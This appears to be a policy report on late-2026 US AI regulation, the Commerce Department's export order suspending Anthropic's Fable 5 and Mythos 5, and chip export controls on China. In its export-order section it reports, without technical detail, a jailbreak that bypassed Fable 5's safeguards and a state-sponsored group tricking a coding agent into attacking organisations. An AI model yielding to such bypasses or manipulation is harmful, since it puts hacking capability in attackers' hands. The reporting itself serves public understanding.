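AI developers had begun asking for federal regulation before the break-ins. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day of Trump's June order, proposed a federal framework with severe-risk evaluations and outside audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that the framework's most important requirements depended on testing methods and certified assessors that did not yet exist. The same problem would affect the FRONTIER Act, which gives the government 180 days to write rules for licensing verification organisations.

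In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the government to support international work on ways to deliberately control the speed of automated AI development. Rep. Whitesides's office presents the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to the statement. The bill would track how far AI systems are building their successors.

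Anthropic drafted its own bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the company's October proposal would require testing and independent evaluation, and would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also override some state laws, including California's. Bullock called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Part of the difference is that the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act first and defend the order afterwards, while Anthropic's bill would require the government to persuade a judge first.

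On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a more demanding law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he wanted companies to assess risks before training a model and the government to be able to block unsafe models. He also suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. He rejected a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Rivalry with China therefore limited the restrictions that even a supporter of binding rules would accept. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further and ban superintelligent AI.

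Suspicion is reasonable when companies help write their own rules. A large developer can afford audits more easily than a new competitor, and a weak federal law might spare it stricter state laws. But these companies also asked for powers that could delay their own products, more than most of them had supported in 2024.

The White House still preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, described a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so a company that broke it would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. The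 commitments partly overlap with the federal bills, which suggests that the remaining dispute was largely about whether to make them legally binding.

### Money and the midterms

Both sides of the regulation debate funded political campaigns. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in January 2026 that it had raised $125 million in 2025. It opposed strict state rules, and its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act. In February, Anthropic said it had given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. These figures are self-reported and predate the main campaign, so they do not show what either side had spent by November.

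Most Americans favoured more regulation even before the summer's incidents. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey from earlier that year in which 65 per cent of Americans, and 53 per cent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections on 3 November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centres. These results are weaker evidence of demand for frontier safety rules than they seem, because the poll combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose over electricity bills or water use.

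The election changed the bargaining. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, had said he would reject a federal law that prevented states from setting stricter rules.

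That same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs's office describes the bill as a broad safety law in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). In the Senate, Republican Majority Leader John Thune had been drafting a bill on catastrophic risks with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*.

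None of these proposals was law on 4 December 2026:

| Proposal | How far it had got |
|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, split into separate bills; 11 had cleared a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House on 23 July and sent to committee |
| Trahan's revision | Summary published on 19 November; full text still to come a week later |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline published on 19 November |
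| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House on 23 July and sent to committee |

Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats. A binding federal rule will still require Republican votes, because Democrats would need 60 senators to overcome a filibuster and two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto by Trump.

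## The export order against Anthropic, June 2026

Ten days after President Trump signed his order on voluntary reviews of frontier models, the Commerce Department forced two frontier models off the market. It acted under the 2018 export law, through a private letter that restricted only foreigners' access, but American users lost access too.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its most advanced model. Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software, was for government bodies and selected companies. Fable 5 was for the public and had extra safeguards against misuse, including hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others tested these safeguards for thousands of hours before the release.

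Three days later, at 5:21 pm on a Friday, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even an engineer on its own staff in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to a Reuters report published by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Gizmodo reports that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

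Officials and Anthropic staff then talked almost every day. Fortune (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, stayed in the background to reduce friction while Tom Brown, a co-founder, met Lutnick. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners, American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the Mythos 5 exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own.

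Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). His letter, as DW describes it, recorded that Anthropic had agreed to:

- look for security risks and deal with them
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic could sell its models again, but it had accepted duties that no federal statute or published rule imposed, including some for models it had not yet built.

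### How serious was the bypass?

In the letter of 12 June, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Gizmodo notes that he did not mention cybersecurity. But Anthropic understood from officials that they were worried about a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Amazon had found the jailbreak and that the government thought it gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

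David Sacks, who was no longer Trump's AI adviser, defended the order, claiming that the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). According to Sacks, officials first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when it refused.

Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only a few minor software flaws, all already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. It also argued that no developer can yet build safeguards that cannot be bypassed, and that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, developers would have to stop releasing new models. Anthropic tried to make bypasses narrow or hard to find and watched for attacks, which is why it kept Fable customers' data for 30 days.

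The comparison with GPT-5.5 is Anthropic's best point, because the government took no action against that model. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter, although people in their field were also losing a tool for defensive work. Still, Anthropic based its judgment of the danger on a report that it only believed was behind the order. Lutnick's letter contained no technical evidence and no standard for how serious a bypass had to be.

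### How an export law reached American users

Export law covers "technology" as well as goods, roughly meaning the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Lutnick treated the two models as technology and restricted both exports abroad and releases to foreigners inside the United States ("deemed exports"), so the licence requirement covered every foreign user, inside the United States or abroad. It affected Americans only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners, and a company that checked its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans.

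Lutnick cited two powers. The first, under the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert quoted by Reuters said the department had never used this power before. The second, under the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military intelligence service.

Lawyers doubted that using a model over a network is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a user sends a question and receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that mere "potential access" to technology is not a release. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House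 passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access. This is only modest evidence that many members thought BIS lacked that power, since legislatures also pass laws to remove doubt.

The government's best answer may be distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to huge numbers of questions. With enough access, a rival can use it to copy much of what a model can do. Harvard Law Review replies that an engineer can laboriously reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet giving that version to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export.

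Rozenshtein suggests that a model's answer might be controlled technology if it helps someone build a hacking tool. That reading would support a ban on dangerous answers, but Lutnick restricted the whole model, including its harmless uses.

A control on the weights would be easier to defend, because they are the technology itself. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would mainly affect the company's foreign engineers, including some it might need to repair the safeguards. Even the January 2025 control on model weights, which the Trump administration had abandoned, did not cover most foreign employees or use over a network.

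The letter's worldwide scope was also hard to justify. The military intelligence provision concerns a fixed list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick used it to cut off Canadians and Britons too. Mayer Brown thinks the risk he identified had some factual basis, given the models' reported hacking abilities, but calls a worldwide requirement on that ground unprecedented.

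In a letter on 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act sets out for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that an order issued by letter did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). He can cite the word "interim" in the statute, since an emergency control would be of little use if it had to wait for public comments.

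Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argues that if a bypass might give foreigners dangerous capabilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later. Speed does matter, because an attacker could exploit a bypass the same evening. But this argument justifies a ban of a few days better than one of 18 days, which was long enough for other agencies to examine the evidence.

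No court decided whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June after losing access to Fable 5. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the statute, one of the few claims that the 2018 Act leaves open. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that the case ended after access returned. Anthropic had recently filed for a stock market listing, so it had a strong reason to negotiate instead of spending months in court.

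### The limit on GPT-5.6

The government restricted OpenAI's next model by request, without issuing an order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked the company to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

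OpenAI agreed and began a limited release on 26 June. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had expected to stagger the launch, but had not expected the government to approve each customer and limit the release to about 20 partners. OpenAI wrote that it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model further, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July.

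| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Letter imposing a licence requirement | Request from two White House offices |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Who was to lose access | All foreign nationals | Everyone except approved partners |
| Threatened penalty | Criminal and civil | None |
| Duration | 12 to 30 June, with an exemption from 26 June | 26 June to 9 July |

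The request to OpenAI was broader in one respect, because it kept out most Americans, which an export control cannot do directly. OpenAI could legally have refused, so the request fails the first test of a binding rule. But OpenAI behaved much as if it were bound. It had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

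The administration was inconsistent about whether it was approving models. When Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported a "green light" for the wider release, a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted". A week earlier, Lutnick had announced that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

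### Binding power without a standard

In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, writes that the order settled that the government, not the companies, will decide whether a model is too dangerous. In practice he has a point, since the letter imposed a duty, threatened prosecution and took two models offline within hours, all without a new law.

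But export law is a poor substitute for a safety law. It cannot easily stop a company from training a dangerous model or letting its American staff use one. Harvard Law Review also notes that export rules exempt widely published software. BIS may therefore have less power over a model whose weights anyone can download than over one kept on guarded servers.

People also had reason to suspect a grudge. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's models.

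The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens that suspicion, though it came before OpenAI's launch, whereas Anthropic was threatened with prosecution after launching. If Anthropic had refused to fix the problem, as Sacks claimed, that could explain the difference. Without a published standard, outsiders could not tell whether the decision was sound or vindictive.

Officials also lacked a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. A source told Axios, in *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, that having one might have made the export controls unnecessary. The government's testing centre had a budget of $15 million, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the centre needed $84 million a year to carry out Trump's AI plan.

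Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set by statute. The FRONTIER Act would supply much of what the letter lacked, including a defined risk, a time limit and a quick hearing.

### Foreign customers

Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost the models without warning and had no contractual remedy. They recommend that smaller states negotiate guaranteed access and keep open-weight models, which they can run on their own computers, as a fallback. They add that the immediate danger to these states' cyber defences is limited, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic security failings.

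Competitors quickly used the ban in their advertising. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model the next day and promised access without borders. Sakana, a Japanese company, advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Z.ai must have developed its model before the order, so the ban may have influenced how the company marketed the model but did not lead to its development. Neither example shows how many customers switched.

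Switching would also have meant using a weaker model. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British and American test of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, in July. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models with their safeguards turned off. Many customers would accept a weaker model for routine work if nobody could switch it off.

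The order therefore undercut the administration's policy of spreading American AI abroad. Allies now had the same experience with American models that Chinese buyers had with the H20 chip.

### China, or misuse by anyone

Lutnick's fear of foreign intelligence services had some basis. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked its coding agent into attacking about 30 organisations, and that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. But the letter's wording is weak evidence of his motive, because the military intelligence provision required him to cite such a danger.

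The order's scope does not fit either motive well. The government did not need to cut off a legal technology company's developers in Canada to stop Chinese spies, and stopping misuse by anyone would have required restricting American criminals too. The second mismatch exists because export law gives BIS no direct power over Americans who use an American model at home.

Officials had more freedom in their later decisions, which suggest that they worried about any user they did not trust. The request to OpenAI kept out both Americans and foreigners. The 26 June exemption went to trusted organisations and let their foreign staff use Mythos 5. The commitments that ended the controls concerned security risks and malicious activity in general, with no reported condition about China or users' nationality. Officials probably feared Chinese and Russian intelligence services most, and DW also links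 the limit on GPT-5.6 to them.

Rivalry with China was also a reason to end the ban quickly. Lutnick said the work on Fable 5 would "strengthen America's leadership in AI", and every week without the model gave foreign customers more reason to try a Chinese one.

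## Evasion, remote access and the tightening of late 2026

By 2026 a Chinese developer that could not legally buy the best American chips could still buy smuggled ones or rent chips in a data centre abroad. Smuggling was already a crime, but lawyers generally thought renting was legal until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a new rule in November 2026.

### Smuggling and the agency that polices it

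Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought into China. CNAS, a Washington security think tank, estimated in 2025 that the number for 2024 was between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smugglers hide their sales and researchers must work from scattered cases. Smuggling would do little to weaken the controls at the low end of the range but would seriously undermine them at the high end.

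In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a smuggling case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. On the same day, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The prosecution still made sense, since smuggling avoids the checks on buyers that come with a licensed sale, but the timing made it harder to present the H200 itself as a grave danger.

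The large corporate penalties have mostly concerned products other than AI chips. Seagate agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million for selling hard drives to Huawei. In July 2025 Cadence, which makes chip-design software, pleaded guilty and agreed to pay more than $140 million over sales to China's National University of Defense Technology, whose supercomputers BIS had linked to work on nuclear explosives. Both companies had sold to organisations on the Entity List, and such cases are easier to prove than one against a seller whose chips disappeared after reaching a data centre in Malaysia.

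BIS is a small agency for this work, with a 2024 budget of about $191 million, not much more than the value of the chips in the Texas case. Its licensing work has also grown. PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025) cites the bureau's estimate that ending a fast route for three plants in China, owned by Intel, Samsung and SK hynix, would add about 1,000 applications a year.

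### Renting instead of buying

A company in Shanghai might rent computing power from a cloud provider that has chips in Malaysia. It sends its program and training data over the network, the chips train the model, and the company downloads the weights. It ends up with the same model it would have trained on its own chips, although the provider can cut off its access to the chips at any time.

BIS had long accepted that renting out computing power remotely was not an export. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a 2009 opinion, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the bureau's reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". That reasoning was sensible for ordinary business computing, but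 it suits the chip controls badly because they are meant to deny China the chips' computing power, which a renter still gets.

As BIS tightened its controls on China, data centres multiplied nearby. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the top ten importers of AI chips, well above what their economies would suggest. Some of those chips probably went on to China illegally, but an operator had less reason to smuggle chips that it could openly rent to Chinese customers. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026. If that is roughly right, controls on shipments alone did not cover one of China's main sources of advanced computing.

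BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it power over such rentals, but the bill had not become law when BIS decided to act without it.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS announced the rule on 15 November and filed the text for public inspection the next day, so most accounts date it to 16 November. It took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

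The rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if the seller knows that the centre will give companies from certain countries access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule also covers the foreign subsidiaries of companies from these countries.

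The limit of about 758 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,824) is very little computing power for a frontier developer. At 40 per cent of their dense 16-bit speed, these chips would take more than ten years to complete the 10^26 operations that define a frontier model in California's law. WilmerHale notes that the AI diffusion rule let companies export more than twice that amount as a small order, without a licence.

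The limit applies to all such customers of a data centre together. Ten Chinese start-ups renting 80 H100s each would put a centre over it. Separate sites count as one if they share work as a single system, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a cluster across several buildings.

A Chinese company could still try renting 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected data centres. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips need to keep exchanging results, and connecting the centres would make them count as one data centre. But the company could run a finished model in all ten, since each copy can answer users independently. The limit therefore restricts training more than use.

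According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), sellers must now get information about how a data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone from a listed country owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly. If the centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the prohibited use. The duty also covers work done through a middleman. If a Japanese customer uses the centre to train a model for a Chinese company, the seller may need a licence even though no Chinese company has an account there.

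The rule continues to apply after delivery. If a Malaysian operator buys 2,000 H100s to serve local banks and later decides to rent 1,000 of them to Tencent, it needs a licence. BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, even though the chips stay where they are. Data centres that already served Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

BIS will review data centre applications case by case, while direct sales of Blackwell chips to China still face a presumption of denial. A Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of using 1,000 Blackwells in Malaysia than of importing them. Legal 500 points out that BIS has not explained which factors it will consider, or what happens to an existing centre that has applied but has no licence when the 90 days run out.

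### The exemption for recommender systems

A data centre can exceed the limit without a licence if it provides the computing power only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products, posts or videos. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. ByteDance, for example, could rent thousands of H100s to decide which videos TikTok shows people, but its supplier would need a licence if ByteDance used them to create videos.

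The exemption spares an ordinary and very large business. It is also hard to enforce, because a chip used to recommend videos can later be used to train a language model, and BIS would have to rely on the data centre's records to discover the change.

### Five countries, American operators and foundries

The new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies whatever the buyer plans to do with the chips. Buyers with an American parent are exempt, but National Law Review says their suppliers must send BIS monthly reports listing the products, quantities, TPP and everyone involved. The Vanguard USA reports that if a country tolerates evasion, the Commerce Department may respond with import restrictions as well as additions to the Entity List.

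The exemption for American buyers doesn't apply to the 12 million TPP limit. Microsoft could send chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence for Malaysia, but it would need a licence to rent 1,000 H100s there to Alibaba. Data centres in the United States seem to fall outside the limit, because chips that stay in the country are not exported. The unfinished cloud rule of 2024 would at least have made American providers identify such customers.

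BIS also made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign foundries undetected. Foundries and packaging firms now need a licence to hand over certain powerful chips unless the designer has approved or authorized status. Holland & Knight warns that this will immediately disrupt work for Israeli designers that BIS has not already approved, because Israeli companies cannot qualify as authorized.

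### Had BIS already banned renting?

BIS claimed that some renting had been illegal since its October 2023 chip rule. That rule required a licence for chips sent anywhere "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. BIS now says the phrase always covered chips for a foreign data centre if a Chinese company was going to use more than half of the centre's computing power remotely. It told companies that had violated the requirement to report themselves.

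Companies had good reasons to read the 2023 rule differently. It did not mention renting, and the cloud rule that BIS proposed three months later contained no general ban on it. But BIS's new interpretation does not cover all renting, and building a data centre for a single Chinese tenant looks a lot like buying chips on that tenant's behalf.

The new rule has a stronger legal basis when chips are still on their way to a data centre. Sending them to Malaysia is plainly an export, and BIS has often made exports depend on how the buyer will use the goods. But when a foreign operator starts renting chips it already owns to a new customer, BIS is in effect regulating a foreign company's service. The export regulations support BIS's claim to authority here because they count a change of use within a country as a transfer. WilmerHale still find it unclear whether the 2018 Act supports every part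 of the rule, especially since BIS had asked Congress for power over remote access.

The bureau also distanced itself from its own rule, describing the text in its announcement as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). WilmerHale take this as evidence of a split within the government over whether to issue the rule. BIS still has to decide licence applications and investigate violations, so if it is reluctant, it could weaken the rule without amending it.

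### Megaspeed and the crisis at Nvidia

BIS issued the rule during a leadership crisis at Nvidia. Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, already faced allegations that it had helped provide restricted chips to China. On 29 October 2026 The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive with close ties to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang acknowledged a relationship with her and resigned on 12 November. The board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied the directors, according to Lau and colleagues.

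The public evidence does not establish that Huang knew of any smuggling. The Times also reported that Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. That sequence does not show that the lawyers caused the transfer, and the Commerce Department said it had followed proper procedure. House Democrats opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family had influenced his decisions.

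On 23 November the government added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List. A listing requires reasonable cause, a much lower standard than proof of a crime. BIS had suspended its rule extending such listings to affiliated companies, and it prolonged that suspension until 10 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk. A listed company's affiliate could therefore keep buying goods that did not otherwise need a licence. This gap had become less important for advanced chips in Singapore, where most buyers needed a licence anyway.

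The crisis helped chip restrictions that were already under way. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports that Senator Jim Banks had got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate version of the annual defence bill in July. But the defence bill was in trouble. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its version by only 219 to 206, while Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate version over military action involving Iran and the level of spending.

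In November the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions to the final defence bill. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had persuaded negotiators to remove the milder GAIN AI Act at the same stage. Nvidia had much less goodwill in Congress after the Megaspeed reports, and Huang spent 3 December answering senators' questions about the company's compliance with export controls.

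### Three chip bills

Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include three chip bills that same day. Eastland reported their contents on 4 December, based on people familiar with the negotiations:

| Bill | Main requirement | Choices left to officials |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | No sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern, plus limits on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips | Licences for weaker chips, such as the H200 |
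| Chip Security Act | A way to track the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad | The tracking method |
| MATCH Act | Tighter limits on foreign chipmaking machines, after talks with allies | Permission to service restricted machines |

Reports differ on how long the AI OVERWATCH ban would last. Eastland says at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues call a revised November version permanent. Negotiators had not released the final defence bill by 4 December, so the question remained open. The reports may describe different drafts, or the law might make the ban permanent but let officials raise the performance limit after 18 months.

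An 18-month ban might keep China about one chip generation behind, then let it buy Blackwells once Nvidia had something much better. A permanent ban would fit the aim Jake Sullivan announced in 2022, which was to keep as large a lead as possible.

Officials could implement the Chip Security Act with the signal-timing method that BIS had suggested in the diffusion rule. Light travels roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a signal from a trusted server in Singapore reaches a chip and returns within 5 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 500 kilometres away, which rules out Shanghai. A slow reply is less informative because network congestion could also cause it. Tracking can expose a smuggled chip, but it would not reveal that a chip held legally in Malaysia was training a Chinese model.

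Nvidia and other companies had said through an industry group that tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can give government auditors the location of chips. The announcement weakens the companies' objection, though it doesn't show that the software would work against an owner determined to disguise where its chips are.

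Chipmaking companies won some concessions in the MATCH Act. An earlier version would have banned ASML and others from servicing certain machines already in China. The revised bill would instead require them to get American permission, and officials would have to negotiate with allies before imposing controls on foreign companies. China still provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue, so the Dutch government has a large stake in those negotiations.

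As of 4 December 2026, neither chamber had passed the final defence bill. Its prospects were good, since Congress had passed a defence bill every year for about half a century and Trump had repeatedly supported keeping Blackwell chips from China.

### What changes when Congress writes the rule

BIS needed only to issue a new rule to ease H200 sales. To lift a statutory ban on Blackwells, a president would have to persuade Congress to change the law, unless the statute allowed a waiver.

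Chinese cars offer a close comparison. A 2025 Commerce Department rule keeps most of them out of the United States, and lawmakers have proposed putting the ban into statute. Business Today's *US lawmakers move to block Chinese automakers from roads until 2042* notes that this would make the ban significantly harder for a later administration to reverse. But the same bill would let the department exempt particular carmakers from its ownership limits starting in 2030. A similar clause in the AI OVERWATCH Act could restore much of the discretion that the ban removes.

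Trump already opposed selling Blackwells to China, so the congressional ban would constrain him little at first. It would matter more in a future trade negotiation, because his administration could not offer Blackwells as it had offered the H20. Chinese officials would also have less reason to ask for them.

Even under a statute, BIS could investigate few cases or take a narrow view of which chips the ban covers, and outsiders might struggle to force it to do more. The Chip Security Act would leave even more to the agency, because it would have no effect until the Commerce Department chose a tracking method and required companies to use it.

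Congress could also make the controls too rigid. BIS was able to restrict the A800 without a vote in Congress. If Congress fixed a performance limit in law and gave BIS no power to tighten it, a company could sell another chip designed to stay just under it until Congress acted again.

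## What the controls did to Chinese computing power and to the race

By late 2026 the chip controls had almost certainly reduced China's computing power. It is harder to tell how much that slowed Chinese AI. Even a clear slowdown would not show that the controls made AI safer, because a country can fall behind without anyone becoming more careful.

### China's share of AI compute

Researchers usually count AI chips in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's arithmetic speed with that of Nvidia's H100. An H20 counts as about 0.15. The unit leaves out memory speed, so it understates how useful the H20 and similar chips are for running trained models.

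Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates where chips end up from customs records and domestic production figures. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72 per cent of AI compute has gone to the United States and 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the US share at about 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent. The difference doesn't prove that China's share fell, because the earlier study counted only supercomputers it found in public data. But Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and that this share had been shrinking.

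The newsletter ChinaTalk tried to count every chip that Chinese companies can use, including those they rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives these estimates in H100-equivalents:

| Source of the chips | Middle estimate | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from American companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
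| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that leading chip designers had sold worldwide. Without the rented chips, the share is about 9 per cent, close to Epoch AI's figure.

The smuggling and rental estimates come from simulations that pick a plausible value for each unknown at random, add up the results and repeat this 200,000 times. Their accuracy depends on the guesses about which values are plausible. The estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after news broke of an alleged $2.6 billion smuggling plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro. A colleague who worked backwards from the computing needs of Chinese models also arrived at about 2.8 million, which is reassuring, but ChinaTalk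 is confident only that the number is right to within a factor of ten.

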